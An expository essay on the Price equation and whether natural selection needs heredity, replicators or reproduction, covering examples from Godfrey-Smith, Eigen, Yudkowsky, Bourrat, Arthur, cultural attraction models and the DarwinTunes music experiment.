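Godfrey-Smith collected several cases in which a population has variation, heredity and fitness differences and still doesn't change. One, from an unpublished manuscript by the philosopher Robert Brandon, concerns wealth. Twelve individuals have wealth of 2, 1.67 or 1.33, with four at each level. Two of the richest have two children each, two of the poorest have none, and everyone else has one. Two of the richest and two of the middle group have children one level poorer than themselves, and nobody has children richer than themselves. The new generation again has four individuals at each level.

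Godfrey-Smith puts the heritability in this case at 0.74. The selection term is +0.111, so the breeder's equation predicts a rise of about 0.08. No rise occurs, because inheritance has a downward bias that the slope alone doesn't measure. This bias makes the transmission term −0.111, which cancels the selection term.

In Godfrey-Smith's other example, where one of six parents had seven of the twelve offspring, selection fails to raise the average for a different reason. The parent-offspring slope is 0.857 and the selection term is 0.25, which predicts a rise of 0.214. But the slope counts all six parents equally, while more than half of the next generation came from the parent whose offspring resembled it least. This mismatch removes 0.143 of the predicted rise, and the remaining 0.071 is lost because the fitted line sits slightly too low. Weighting parents by their number of offspring would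 account for the mismatch. But heredity and fitness would then no longer be separate, and keeping them separate was the appeal of having a list of conditions.

Selection that favours the middle of the range can also leave a population unchanged. Suppose plants with two copies of allele A are tall, those with two copies of a are short, and those with one of each are intermediate and the most fertile. If only the intermediates breed, a quarter of their offspring are tall, half are intermediate and a quarter are short. A population that starts in those proportions returns to them every generation, however strong the selection. Its selection term for height is zero because tall and short plants have the same fitness.

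Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, concluded from cases like these that the traditional conditions require the wrong thing. In his view, the correlation that matters is between an ancestor's fitness and the average trait value of its offspring. Godfrey-Smith objected that this correlation can exist even when the parents don't vary in the trait. Suppose three plants all have height 2. Two of them have one offspring each, of height 2, and the third has four, of height 3. Fitness correlates with offspring height, and the average height rises by 0.667, but differences in height can't have caused the differences in fitness because the parents are all the same height.

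Godfrey-Smith's version of the traditional conditions adds that inheritance must have no directional bias. He also suggests that we might reasonably treat exact cancellation between selection and a bias as a special case. That seems right for Brandon's example, which needs carefully chosen numbers. It is less convincing for a fixed baseline, where the population reaches exact cancellation from any starting point. Such a population may even meet the stricter condition at first, because inheritance has no overall bias when the average is at the baseline. A downward bias appears only as selection moves the average away from it.

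### Keeping a particular type

None of the plants had to match its parent for the average height to rise. Preserving a particular type, such as one exact gene sequence, is harder because inexact copies don't count. The chemist Manfred Eigen developed the standard model of this in 1971, for molecules that copy themselves with errors. One sequence, called the master, has σ times the fitness of every other sequence, and each copy of it is exact with probability Q. The simplest version ignores back mutation, the chance that an error in copying another sequence recreates the master.

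While the master is rare, the average fitness of the population is practically that of the other sequences. For every copy that one of them leaves, a master leaves σ copies, of which σQ are exact. Its share of the population therefore changes by a factor of σQ each generation, and it persists only if σQ is greater than 1:

**Q > 1/σ**

The error threshold is the rate of exact copying that a master sequence must exceed to persist. If the sequence has twice the fitness of its rivals, it must be copied exactly more than half the time. It settles at 80% of the population if 90% of copies are exact and at 20% if 60% are exact, and it disappears if only half are. With a fitness advantage of only 3%, it must be copied exactly more than 97% of the time.

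*Quasispecies Made Simple* explains that the threshold also depends on a sequence's length, because longer sequences have more positions where errors can occur. If each position has a 1% chance of an error, selection can maintain a sequence with a twofold advantage only if it has at most 68 positions. If the chance is one in a hundred million, the maximum is about 69 million positions.

*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* reports that past the threshold, the population loses the master sequence and drifts among the possible sequences, but only on some fitness landscapes. The way the molecules multiply also matters. *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold* considers populations that grow in proportion to the square root of their size, so rare types multiply faster per molecule. In that model, the master sequence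 persists as long as some copies are exact.

Eigen's model is a case of the fixed baseline. With the usual scoring, 1 for the master and 0 for every other type, the average is the master's share of the population. Copies of a master average Q and copies of anything else average 0, so b equals Q and the baseline is zero. For the plants, S was constant, so any positive b produced some permanent gain. Here S shrinks as the master becomes rare, because a rare type contributes little covariance, and if Q is below the threshold the master disappears. Plants can keep getting taller without any exact copies if their baseline moves, but Eigen's master would disappear in one generation without exact copies.

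### Can firms accumulate adaptations?

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the Price equation to argue that competition alone doesn't produce complex design. He was answering Perry Metzger's claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics, and he asked how strong that pressure would be.

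Firms compete, go bankrupt and sometimes spin off new firms. But much of a firm's character comes from its senior people, who can't be copied into a new firm. Yudkowsky argued that if a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, at most about four generations' worth of selection can build up, because the effects of earlier selection have faded. DNA, by contrast, is copied with about one error per hundred million bases per generation. A gene with a 3% advantage can take 768 generations to spread through a population and still be intact at the end, so a later gene's advantage can depend on it.

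He compared bankruptcy to the early death of stars. A star that explodes soon after it forms is less likely to be in the sky when we look up, so the stars we see are a selected group. Nothing copies a long-lived star's features into new stars, though, so no astrophysicist expects to find intricate machinery inside one for making it burn longer. Firms do contain intricate machinery, which Yudkowsky credits to the people who designed it. A complex business practice may take hundreds of bits of information to specify, while survival or bankruptcy supplies only a handful. (Eliminating half of the candidates supplies one bit.)

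Accurate copying isn't enough either. Yudkowsky also considered tiny self-copying machines whose instructions are encrypted so that any error scrambles them. They could copy themselves faithfully for thousands of generations, but they would hardly vary, and the selection term is small when the variance is small. They would also run out of material after a few generations, and with no deaths to free any up, there would be little further selection.

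The essay ends with a list of properties that together are enough for selection to produce complex adaptations:

- entities that replicate
- substantial variation in their characteristics
- substantial variation in their reproduction
- a persistent correlation between the characteristics and reproduction
- accurate inheritance of the characteristics over many generations
- frequent births that replace a large part of the breeding population
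- many rounds in which all of this stays true

Yudkowsky presents the listed properties as sufficient. To rule out firms because they lack some of them, he would need the properties to be necessary, and he argues for that only in part. His remark that the Price equation "only operates" to the extent that characteristics are heritable is true of the short form he uses. The full equation holds for firms whether or not their characteristics are heritable.

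The limit of four generations' worth also assumes a fixed baseline. With that baseline, the greatest gain is b/(1 − b) times S, or four times S when b is 0.8. If new firms start from the current practice of their industry, the baseline moves, and even a weak resemblance between parent and spin-off could steadily lower average costs. In the comments, one reader noted that firms can copy a rival's good idea without reproducing, and another cited the economist Eric Beinhocker's view that business plans, rather than firms, evolve. A third doubted that people copy business plans accurately enough for that.

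The argument is stronger for complex adaptations. The average across firms can improve even when every firm is a poor copy, but a design whose parts only work together needs something closer to Eigen's exact copying. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* supports Yudkowsky by observing that large differences in efficiency between firms persist for a long time. If the best firms could clone themselves, their descendants should have taken over whole industries by now. The essay attributes this persistence to a lack of replication, which it wrongly lists as a requirement of the Price equation.

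Another commenter accepted that complex structures may need all of Yudkowsky's conditions but pointed out that some important changes don't involve complex structures. Suppose engineers build self-copying machines with a switch that stops them from multiplying, and one machine appears whose offspring lack a working switch. If that machine starts among a million stopped ones and its line doubles every 1,000 seconds, its descendants will match the stopped machines in number after 20 doublings, or about five and a half hours. No second improvement has to build on the first. The commenter also cited Robin Hanson's scenario of space colonists who use up resources as fast as they can. Such colonists might be very rare at first and still dominate the frontier later, without becoming more complex.

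Both examples still depend on inheritance. If the faulty machine's offspring had working switches, the episode would end after one generation. But losing a switch is a simple change, and a lineage can preserve it through 20 doublings far more easily than it can build a complex adaptation.

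## Does natural selection need replicators, or even reproduction?

A population of plants can keep getting taller even if each plant passes on only part of its height. But in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that natural selection requires units that pass from one generation to the next almost unchanged. If he was right, things without gene-like units can't evolve by natural selection, even though the Price equation holds for them. Several philosophers of biology reject this requirement, and some think natural selection can also occur without reproduction.

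### Replicators and interactors

Dawkins called the lasting units replicators. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), he gave them three properties: longevity, fecundity (they produce many copies) and accurate copying. The sequence lasts through a line of copies, but individual DNA molecules don't, because each time a cell copies one, its material is split between two new molecules.

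In Dawkins's view, organisms don't last in this way. A sexually produced animal has a combination of genes that arises once and breaks up when the animal reproduces. The animal also can't pass on most changes to its body. Chromosomes break up too, because matching chromosomes swap segments when eggs and sperm form. Long stretches of DNA break up sooner than short ones, so the replicator is a stretch short enough to survive for many generations. In a species without sex, it would be the whole genome.

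The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that selection acts on whole organisms and can't pick out single genes. Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, credits the philosopher David Hull with clearing up much of this dispute by separating two roles. Hull defines a replicator as something that passes on its structure largely intact, and an interactor as something that deals with its environment as a cohesive whole, so that some replicators multiply more than others. When birds eat the moths that stand out against a tree trunk, the moths are interactors and their colour genes are replicators. Roughly, interactors produce the covariance in the Price equation's selection term, and replicators keep the transmission term small.

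Hull thought an asexual organism, such as a bacterium, could play both roles. Dawkins counted only its genome as a replicator. He called the organism a "vehicle", and later wrote that he had coined the term "not to praise it but to bury it".

### Resemblance without replicators

Godfrey-Smith begins by proposing that Y is a replicate of X if the two are similar in some relevant respect and X helped to produce Y in a way that accounts for the similarity. X doesn't have to do the copying. A page can't photocopy itself, but its contents still determine what appears on the copy. Genes similarly depend on proteins to copy them.

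The causal condition excludes many things that recur in every generation. Parents and children both have thumbs, but the parent's thumb doesn't cause the resemblance, and a parent who loses a thumb can still have a child with two. By contrast, a change to a gene reappears in later copies. A child also isn't a replicate of either parent, because neither parent is responsible for the overall resemblance.

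Replicators explain only how *differences* between parents reappear among their offspring. They don't by themselves explain how each generation rebuilds a complex body, which takes the whole life cycle, including genes. Natural selection depends on differences being inherited, but copying is only one way this can happen. Lewontin's conditions require only that parents and offspring be more alike than pairs of individuals chosen at random.

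This requirement is comparative, so no fixed degree of similarity short of 100% is enough in every population, as Godfrey-Smith stressed again in 2007. If plants always grow to within 5 cm of their parent's height, inheritance is strong in a field where heights range over a metre. But there may be no inheritance of height in a field where all the plants are within 5 cm of one another.

Real cells make proteins from DNA but cannot make DNA from proteins. Godfrey-Smith imagines an organism that can do both, to show that inheritance could occur without a replicator. The organism starts life with DNA, makes proteins from it and then breaks the DNA down. At the end of its life it rebuilds the DNA from the proteins and passes it on, so a change in either form reaches the next generation. The new DNA is indirectly a replicate of the old DNA, but the new proteins are also replicates of the old proteins,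 so a single inherited variant counts as two replicators.

If the cycle has more stages, with more outside influences at each, offspring may still resemble their parents, but it becomes harder to find any one structure responsible for the resemblance. In the extreme case, we can only say that the whole network of causes passes on variation. Birdsong is a mild example, since a young bird takes in its song as sound, stores it in its nervous system and passes it on as sound. Godfrey-Smith thinks much of human culture is more tangled than this.

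*The Replicator in Retrospect* argues from Lewontin's conditions, which require resemblance, and never mentions the Price equation. This may explain why Hendrycks cited it for the mistaken claim that the equation also requires resemblance.

The equation can still help to show how little offspring need to resemble their parents for natural selection to work. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an individual of size 0.75 has three offspring, of sizes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.95. Another, of size 1, has four, of sizes 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1. The two sets of offspring average 0.85 and 0.9, so they differ by only a fifth as much as their parents do, which gives a resemblance slope of 0.2. The selection term is +0.018 and the transmission term is −0.014, so average size rises by about 0.004, in the direction that selection favoured.

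### Types and mutation

Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, treats reproduction as central to Darwinism, since we can't talk about fitness or heritability without knowing who is whose parent. But Bourrat (2019) quotes the book as holding that grouping individuals into types is "in no way essential to Darwinian explanation". A type is a class of individuals that count as the same in some respect, such as all the carriers of one gene variant. Plants can get taller over the generations without exact copying, so no type has to pass from parent to offspring. The Price equation fits this view well, because it uses each individual's trait value and doesn't require grouping individuals into types.

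Reproduction is hard to define. The philosopher James Griesemer proposed that part of the parent's material has to become part of the offspring. Godfrey-Smith objected that this leaves out retroviruses, whose genetic sequence goes from RNA to DNA and back, and whose coat is new in every generation. His 2009 book classes such cases as "scaffolded reproducers", which need something else's machinery to reproduce.

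Bourrat accepts that populations without faithful inheritance evolve, but denies that they do so by natural selection alone. Suppose that an individual of height 2 has two offspring and an individual of height 4 has four. The offspring resemble their parents imperfectly, and average height rises from 3 to 3.38. Suppose also that height depends on head colour, with darker heads making taller individuals, and that head colour changes a little between parent and offspring. Selection explains why the taller parent has more offspring, but not the new head colours, which Bourrat attributes to mutation. The Price equation divides the change in height similarly, with +0.333 in the selection term and about 0.05 in the transmission term.

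Bourrat concludes that it is legitimate to ask both whether natural selection can contribute to evolution when inheritance is imperfect and whether it can be the *only* cause. The answer to the first question is yes, but the answer to the second is no, because imperfect inheritance always introduces mutation. The second standard is stricter than the short form of the Price equation because it rules out even deviations that balance out, since each one creates a new variant.

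Bourrat anticipates the objection that this argument succeeds only by definition, and replies that the three processes have different causes, whatever we think about inheritance. Selection works through differences in stable properties of the individuals themselves, drift works through differences in their circumstances, and mutation produces new stable properties. This division is reasonable, but it doesn't contradict Godfrey-Smith, who never claimed that selection had to act alone. Bourrat presents the two views as complementary.

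Whether inheritance is perfect also depends on how finely we measure. A plant of height 3 and its offspring of height 2.7 are the same type if we round to the nearest whole unit, but not if we measure to one decimal place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that without a principled way to choose the level of detail, the claim that evolution depends on replication becomes arbitrary.

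In a population that met Bourrat's stricter standard, with perfect inheritance and no mutation, selection could only change the proportions of the variants present at the start. Imperfect copying slows selection, but it also supplies the variation that complex adaptations need.

### Generative replicators

Hodgson and Knudsen (2011), in *Underqualified*, also defend replicators, but they agree that not all evolution needs them. Replicators had to evolve from something simpler, so there must have been evolution before them. Hodgson and Knudsen want to know what made it possible for human institutions and technologies to become vastly more complex in a few thousand years.

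Hodgson and Knudsen propose the idea of a generative replicator. Like any replicator, it must help cause its copy, resemble it, and supply the information that makes the two alike. It must also contain something like a program that turns signals from the environment into instructions for the development of whatever houses it. Genes qualify, but nests, burrows, photocopies and prions (misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold) don't. They argue that structures can grow in complexity without limit only if they have generative replicators and copying errors are rare.

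*Underqualified* replies to the philosopher Matt Gers, who had suggested that bicycles reproduce, since we can trace their lineages through two centuries of design. Hodgson and Knudsen answer that a collection of men's and women's bicycles, even if fed with oil, would rust without reproducing. To find out what passes from one bicycle to the next, we have to look at the people who know how to make and use them. Hodgson and Knudsen therefore look for social replicators in the habits of individuals and the routines of organisations, and treat a firm as the interactor that houses its routines.

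They also say that Godfrey-Smith attacks a different idea from theirs in his 2009 book, because he describes a replicator as a thing that copies itself. They see a replicator as a mechanism that stores information and always needs outside help to reproduce.

The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. In 2000, Godfrey-Smith reported that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry thought that, given how chemistry works, only nucleic acids such as DNA can reliably transmit an open-ended range of states in living things. He added that inheritance without replicators might play only a limited part in worlds like ours. But it is hard to establish that unlimited complexity requires program-like instructions. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought human language was the only other system of comparable power, and two examples are too few to show whether a feature they share is essential.

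### Selection that only removes

If selection doesn't need replicators, it may not need reproduction either. Price's definition already covered a shopper choosing apples. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, use Price's term "subset selection" for a process that removes some members of a population and leaves the rest as they were. Examples are a predator killing reindeer, or a recession bankrupting firms. They contrast it with "generative selection", in which the survivors reproduce and imperfect copying creates new variants. (Their 2011 paper calls this "successor selection".)

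Suppose five reindeer have top speeds of 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 km/h, and each year a wolverine kills the slowest.

| Year | Reindeer left | Average speed | Variance | Selection term for the coming year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 60 | 50 | +2.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 62.5 | 31.25 | +2.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 65 | 16.7 | +2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 67.5 | 6.25 | +2.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Each survivor counts as its own descendant, so the transmission term is zero throughout and selection accounts for the whole change. The average rises by 10 km/h in four years, but nothing new has appeared, because the last reindeer was there at the start and could already run at 70 km/h. After the wolverine's next visit, no reindeer are left. Hodgson and Knudsen describe subset selection as a contraction, since each round leaves fewer members and less variation for selection to act on.

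Subset selection can still change a population quickly. If the firms with the most layers of management go bankrupt, the average number of layers in the industry can fall within days. Hodgson and Knudsen add that we can't identify the cause from a count of survivors, and that for the reindeer it could be a wolverine or an avalanche.

Biologists disagree about whether the removal of individuals alone counts as natural selection. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which type B dies faster than type A because it is worse at fighting off disease, and nobody reproduces. Gene frequencies change, which is the textbook criterion for evolution. He still largely accepts the view that such culling is part of natural selection but isn't enough on its own. However, if we must wait for reproduction before deciding whether selection has occurred, it isn't clear whose reproduction to wait for, because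 generations overlap in most species.

Births don't solve the problem if offspring inherit nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes models in which two types last for different lengths of time, but each is equally likely to have offspring of either type. Suppose a population starts with 50 As and 50 Bs. In each period, 10% of the As and half of the Bs die, and newcomers, half of them As, replace the dead. After one period there are 60 As, and their share eventually settles at 83%. This is another fixed baseline, because the newcomers always pull the population back toward an even split. In Bourrat's view there is also a little inheritance of a kind, because an individual that survives unchanged contributes to heritability much as if it had left a perfect copy.

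Selection in a population like this can still favour better copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes simulations by Bourrat that began with no heritability and then allowed small random changes in how faithfully offspring inherited their parents' traits. The populations evolved toward replication, so in these simulations natural selection began without replicators and then produced them.

The wolverine can't produce faster reindeer because there is no new variation. Hodgson and Knudsen's distinction ties new variation to reproduction, but either can occur without the other. Reindeer that reproduced by perfect copying would also never exceed 70 km/h. And something that never reproduces could still change while it persists, with some changes lasting longer than others.

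### The Gaia hypothesis

In the 1970s, James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that the Earth and its living things form a self-regulating system. The sun's output has risen by at least 30% since life began, yet temperatures have stayed within a range that life can tolerate. Dawkins and others objected that natural selection couldn't have produced such a system, because there is only one Earth and it has no offspring.

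*A Pricean Formalization of Gaia* (Bourrat, 2023) uses the Price equation to answer these questions. Under a few simplifying assumptions, it writes the selection term as the product of heritability, the slope of fitness on the trait, and the trait's variance. Each factor corresponds to one of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. A population of one has no variance, so its selection term is zero and any change in the trait comes from the transmission term.

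The result can be different if we look at the planet's parts. In Bourrat's example, the planet's albedo, the share of sunlight it reflects, rises from 0 to 1 in four equal steps. The planet starts with four equal-sized ecosystems, all black (albedo 0). In the first step, one turns white (albedo 1), which raises the planet's albedo to 0.25. In the second, the white ecosystem doubles in size and replaces a black one that dies out, which raises the planet's albedo to 0.5. The four ecosystems' fitnesses in this second step are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the covariance of fitness with albedo is 0.25, so selection among ecosystems accounts for the step's entire change. Bourrat also describes the same history at the level of individual organisms.

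| Albedo of the planet | Planet as one entity | Ecosystems | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | transmission | transmission | transmission |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | transmission | selection | selection |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | transmission | transmission | transmission |
| 0.75 to 1 | transmission | transmission | selection |

All three descriptions are correct, so a zero selection term for the whole planet doesn't prove that selection played no part in changing it. But the example is invented, and another history could have no selection at any level. Bourrat also concedes that the equation can't settle whether growth and survival without reproduction count as natural selection. The paper relies on other arguments for that.

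The white ecosystem first appears in a transmission step, and selection only spreads it. Unlike the reindeer, though, the ecosystems don't dwindle to nothing, because growing ones fill the gaps that dead ones leave, and they don't run out of variation, because they can change while they persist. Repeated rounds of change and spread could in principle build something complex. The Price equation can't show that the result would regulate the planet's temperature, or that it would survive organisms that benefit from it without contributing. Bourrat uses ecological arguments for both claims.

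One of these arguments is that if life on Earth nearly collapsed several times and recovered in a different form each time, the form we see is likely to be one that lasts. The climate scientist Timothy Lenton and colleagues call this sequential selection. If every recovery started from scratch, reaching a lasting form would be a matter of luck. Bourrat suggests that surviving species, or lasting changes to the environment, could carry over from one form to the next, so that later forms build on earlier ones. This would make the planet more stable only if stable parts add up to a stable whole, which Bourrat says still needs testing.

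### A population of one

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that a single thing can develop complex adaptations without reproducing. The paper adapts an example from Dawkins, using a single combination lock that is never copied. The lock has 23 letter wheels, and the correct setting spells out a line from *Hamlet*. Spinning all the wheels once a second until every letter comes up right at the same time would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel instead stays in place once it shows the right letter, the task takes about ten minutes, even if the wheels have to come right in a fixed order.

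Keeping partial successes matters far more than having a large population. With a billion random tries, one person can expect to find a sequence of about 6 letters. A billion people making a billion tries each can expect to find only about 12. Arthur therefore defines cumulative selection by its speed: the time it takes must grow much more slowly with the complexity of the result than it does in a random search. The paper gives three conditions for it:

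1. The features of the thing vary randomly over time.
2. Some of its states last longer than others.
3. The variation is slow enough not to destroy earlier gains.

The third condition replaces heredity, and the limit on variation is a version of Eigen's error threshold. Arthur derives Lewontin's conditions as a special case by treating a whole population as the single thing and the list of its members' traits as its state.

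The wolverine doesn't meet these conditions, because it only filters a fixed set of reindeer. Arthur compares such cases to a stack of sieves with finer and finer mesh. The beads at the bottom have passed through many sieves, but the finest one alone would have given the same result. Groups of related species, by contrast, can change as they survive. If groups with more species are less likely to die out, and a group gains and loses species over time, its diversity can be subject to cumulative selection.

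The selection term of the Price equation is zero for the lock, because a population of one lock has no variance. It is still zero if we move down a level, as Bourrat did for the planet, and treat the 23 wheels as the population. Each wheel scores 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, but every wheel persists and so has a fitness of 1. All the progress is in the transmission term. A selection term of zero therefore can't rule out cumulative selection in Arthur's sense.

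The lock shows that reproduction isn't logically necessary for building something new. It is less clear how often anything in nature works this way. The model's rules keep the lock's wheels in place when they are right. In nature, each partial success would have to make the whole thing, or that part of it, last longer.

Most of Arthur's biological examples also contain parts that multiply. One is Pando, a 40-hectare grove of quaking aspen whose trees are all stems of a single plant. New stems come up within 30 or 40 metres of old ones, and those in good soil or away from grazing animals last longer, so the grove becomes denser where conditions are good. Pando as a whole doesn't have to reproduce for this to happen, but its stems keep producing new stems. Much the same could be said of a field of plants.

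Arthur's example with no multiplication at any level is the training of a neural network. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters by small amounts, and settings close to the best ones change less, so they last longer. Training produces new abilities, but the algorithm calculates which direction of change will reduce the network's errors and moves the parameters that way. Chance enters mainly through the choice of training examples for each step. Training therefore fits poorly with the condition that variation be random. Arthur excludes learning French on similar grounds, since nobody learns it by making random sounds until French speakers respond.

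A population of one is also fragile. Arthur notes that the conditions assume the thing survives its own variations. A fatal mutation in one bacterium in a million removes a millionth of the population, but a fatal change in something that exists only once ends the process.

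## Does the equation work for culture, where people reconstruct what they learn?

Nobody can copy an idea directly from another person's head. A cook who wants a friend's soup recipe tastes the soup, perhaps watches some of the cooking, and works out the rest. The new soup will differ from the old one, but less randomly than a mutated gene differs from the original, because the cook may drop a step that seemed pointless or fix what looked like a mistake. Yet recipes, songs and languages last for centuries and change gradually, much as species do.

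Culture is the main test of evolution without exact copying because people reconstruct what they learn. The Price equation still holds, but researchers dispute how much selection explains when learners change ideas so often, and often in the same direction.

### Cultural attraction

The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that traditions are stable because of how people's minds reconstruct them. *An Objection to the Memetic Approach to Culture* (Sperber 2000) compares a meaningless scribble with a five-pointed star. If each person in a line glances at the previous person's drawing and then reproduces it, the scribble soon changes beyond recognition, but the star lasts. It lasts because people recognise the figure and draw a star of their own, leaving out the previous person's wobbles, not because they are better at copying stars.

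When people's reconstructions tend toward a particular form, Sperber calls that form an attractor and the process cultural attraction. An attractor can preserve a tradition even when people copy it very poorly, but it leaves less for selection to explain. If people rebuild a folk tale around the same plot whichever storyteller they heard, it hardly matters which storytellers drew the largest audiences. A single attractor is a fixed baseline, so the total gain from selection is at most bS/(1 − b). A strong pull makes b low, so this limit is small.

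### Henrich and Boyd's models

The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd accepted Sperber's premises but argued that selection can still matter. Their paper *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (2002) contains three models in which it does, even though learners reconstruct ideas inaccurately.

One model has more than one attractor. Suppose beliefs about the moon lie on a scale from 0 (it is a conscious being with feelings and plans) to 1 (it is a lifeless rock). Beliefs in between, such as that the moon is conscious only when it is full, are hard to make sense of, so a learner who hears a belief at 0.8 will probably end up close to 1. Before long, nearly everyone is near one end or the other. Learners still reconstruct the belief, but the attractors now correct their errors, and a weak preference for some teachers over others can determine which belief becomes common.

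If people who think the moon is a rock attract 10% more learners than people who think it is alive, they grow from a tenth of the population to nine tenths in 47 generations. This only works if learners rarely end up with the opposite belief from their teacher's. If 5% of the rock-believers' pupils come away thinking the moon is alive, and no pupils switch the other way, the rock belief settles at 45% of the population. If more than about 9% switch, it dies out, for the same reason that Eigen's master sequence does. The attractors therefore have to pull learners strongly toward whichever belief is nearer, without much favouring either one.

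In another of the models, ideas are discrete and learners are very inaccurate. A simple example shows how a population can be more reliable than its members. Everyone starts with idea A, the alternative is B, and a learner misreads each teacher 20% of the time. If each learner watches one teacher, A's share falls to 80%, then 68%, and eventually 50%, at which point A is no more common than B and the tradition is lost. If each learner instead watches five teachers and adopts whichever idea seems more common among them, only about 6% get it wrong in the first generation, and A's share settles at about 85%.

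The remaining model gives conditions under which a continuously varying skill can improve over many generations despite heavy losses in learning. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, took up the same problem with a model based on the Price equation. Everyone in a population of N people tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical imitation falls short by an amount α, and β measures how widely the imitations scatter. The result is:

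**change in mean skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)**

Most learners do worse than the expert. But in a large enough group, somebody is likely to do better, through luck or insight, and the next generation copies that person. With α = 5 and β = 1, mean skill falls by about 0.5 per generation in a group of 50 but rises by about 0.2 in a group of 100 and 2.5 in a group of 1,000. For the group of 100, the selection term is +4.605, because everyone learns from the best, and the transmission term is −4.423. Mean skill has no upper limit, because each generation falls short of its own expert rather than returning toward a fixed form.

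These models prove that inaccurate learning doesn't rule out selection. We can't use them to determine which kind of baseline a real tradition has, or whether learners can identify the best teacher.

### Where does design come from?

In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) uses the Price equation to work out what would count as evidence of cultural selection, with song as the example. A song's entropy measures how hard its next note is to predict, so a song that uses few notes and repeats its phrases has low entropy. Low-entropy songs are easier to learn, so if entropy falls over the generations, songs will seem better and better designed for human singers.

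A singer's fitness is the number of learners the singer influences. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations under three sets of assumptions. Each learner drew on five singers from the previous generation.

| Who attracts more learners | What learners do to the songs | Selection term | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singers of simple songs | Keep the same entropy on average | Negative | About zero |
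| Nobody in particular | Simplify them slightly | About zero | Negative |
| Singers of complex songs | Simplify them | Positive | Negative, and larger |

Entropy fell steadily in all three cases, and the graphs look almost identical. In the last case, people admired elaborate songs and sought out the virtuosos, but songs became simpler because pupils forgot the surprising parts and replaced them with more obvious ones.

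A biologist who sees a trait change steadily in a useful direction can usually infer selection, because mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful and the transmission term is normally close to zero. Nettle argues that this inference fails for culture. Cells copy DNA regardless of the message it carries, but people learn songs and recipes for their own purposes and often have reason to change them, as AI developers have reason to change a model.

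Some experiments remove selection. In a transmission chain, each participant learns a story or a made-up language and reproduces it for the next. Everyone has one successor, so fitness doesn't vary and the selection term is zero, but the material still changes in consistent directions. Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, cite chains in which made-up languages acquired fundamental properties of real ones. Nettle adds the examples of regular grammar, verse conventions and rhythms found in music around the world, and suggests that transmission may produce most of the design in culture.

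The two terms can also have the same sign. Nettle describes an experiment in which Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas measured separately which urban legends people chose to read and how people changed them in retelling. Disgusting content had an advantage at both stages.

Transmission chains show that learners' biases can produce design, but they can't show how strong selection is elsewhere, because the experimenters have excluded it. They also test learners' biases on easy cases, such as rhythms. A rhythm only has to suit the people who learn it, so their memories will tend to improve it. A kayak also has to work at sea, so learners will improve it only if they understand boats or can test their changes.

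Culture can affect whether people survive and have children through either term of the equation. Selection helps if people copy those who are healthy or well fed. But if the most influential people gave up having children for their careers, copying them lowers the birth rate, which is one proposed explanation for small families. Useful practices may also spread through the transmission term, because human minds evolved to shift behaviour in useful directions. In that case, Nettle argues, the benefit is due to the genetic selection that shaped those minds.

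Nettle also doubts that cultural fitness always has a clear meaning. When two people work out a theory together, each influences the other, so neither is simply the other's ancestor. We could instead treat each version of the theory as a member of the population, since later versions can't influence earlier ones. But if a version draws a little on nearly everything that came before, as a song often does, we can't usefully say what it descends from.

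Nettle would therefore reserve the word "Darwinian" for cases with clear lines of descent in which selection explains much of the design. Darwin's predecessor Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought organisms changed in directions that met their needs, in which case the transmission term would account for the design. By this standard, much of culture is closer to Lamarck's theory than to Darwin's.

### DarwinTunes

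MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of music by public choice*, measured both terms of the equation in a population of music. On their website, DarwinTunes, visitors rated short loops of computer-made sound. According to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*, the program first used random processes to make a varied stock of loops, and it kept 100 of them in each generation. Listeners scored them on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it". The program then bred from the top-rated loops by swapping code between two parents and adding random mutations, and then removed the parents.

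The experiment ran for 2,513 generations with 6,931 listeners. The news service Inside Science gives totals of 50,480 loops and 85,533 ratings, an average of fewer than two ratings per loop. Selection was therefore noisy, because one listener's mood could decide whether a loop survived. It still worked, and the loops came to sound like electronic dance music.

The researchers later measured the improvement by asking listeners to rate loops from different generations side by side. Average appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off. Loops with clear chords or complex rhythms tended to get higher ratings, and these traits levelled off at around the same time.

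The plateau might have occurred because the loops had become so similar that listeners had little to choose between, or so good that no further change in chords or rhythm would please anyone more. Either would have shrunk the selection term, by reducing the variance or the slope. Alternatively, good loops might have begun to produce worse daughters, which would have made the transmission term more negative.

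MacCallum and colleagues used the Price equation to attribute the plateau mostly to a decline in how faithfully loops were transmitted. The loops still fell short of the combination of chords and rhythm that the researchers estimated listeners would like best, but daughter loops had become too different from their parents. According to Scientific American, the researchers had two likely explanations. Breeding might separate pieces of code that work well together, or mutations might easily spoil the delicate structures that make a loop pleasant.

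Breeding can't do this kind of damage to random noise. As the loops got better, it could do more damage, until it roughly cancelled the gains from listeners' choices, much as with a fixed baseline.

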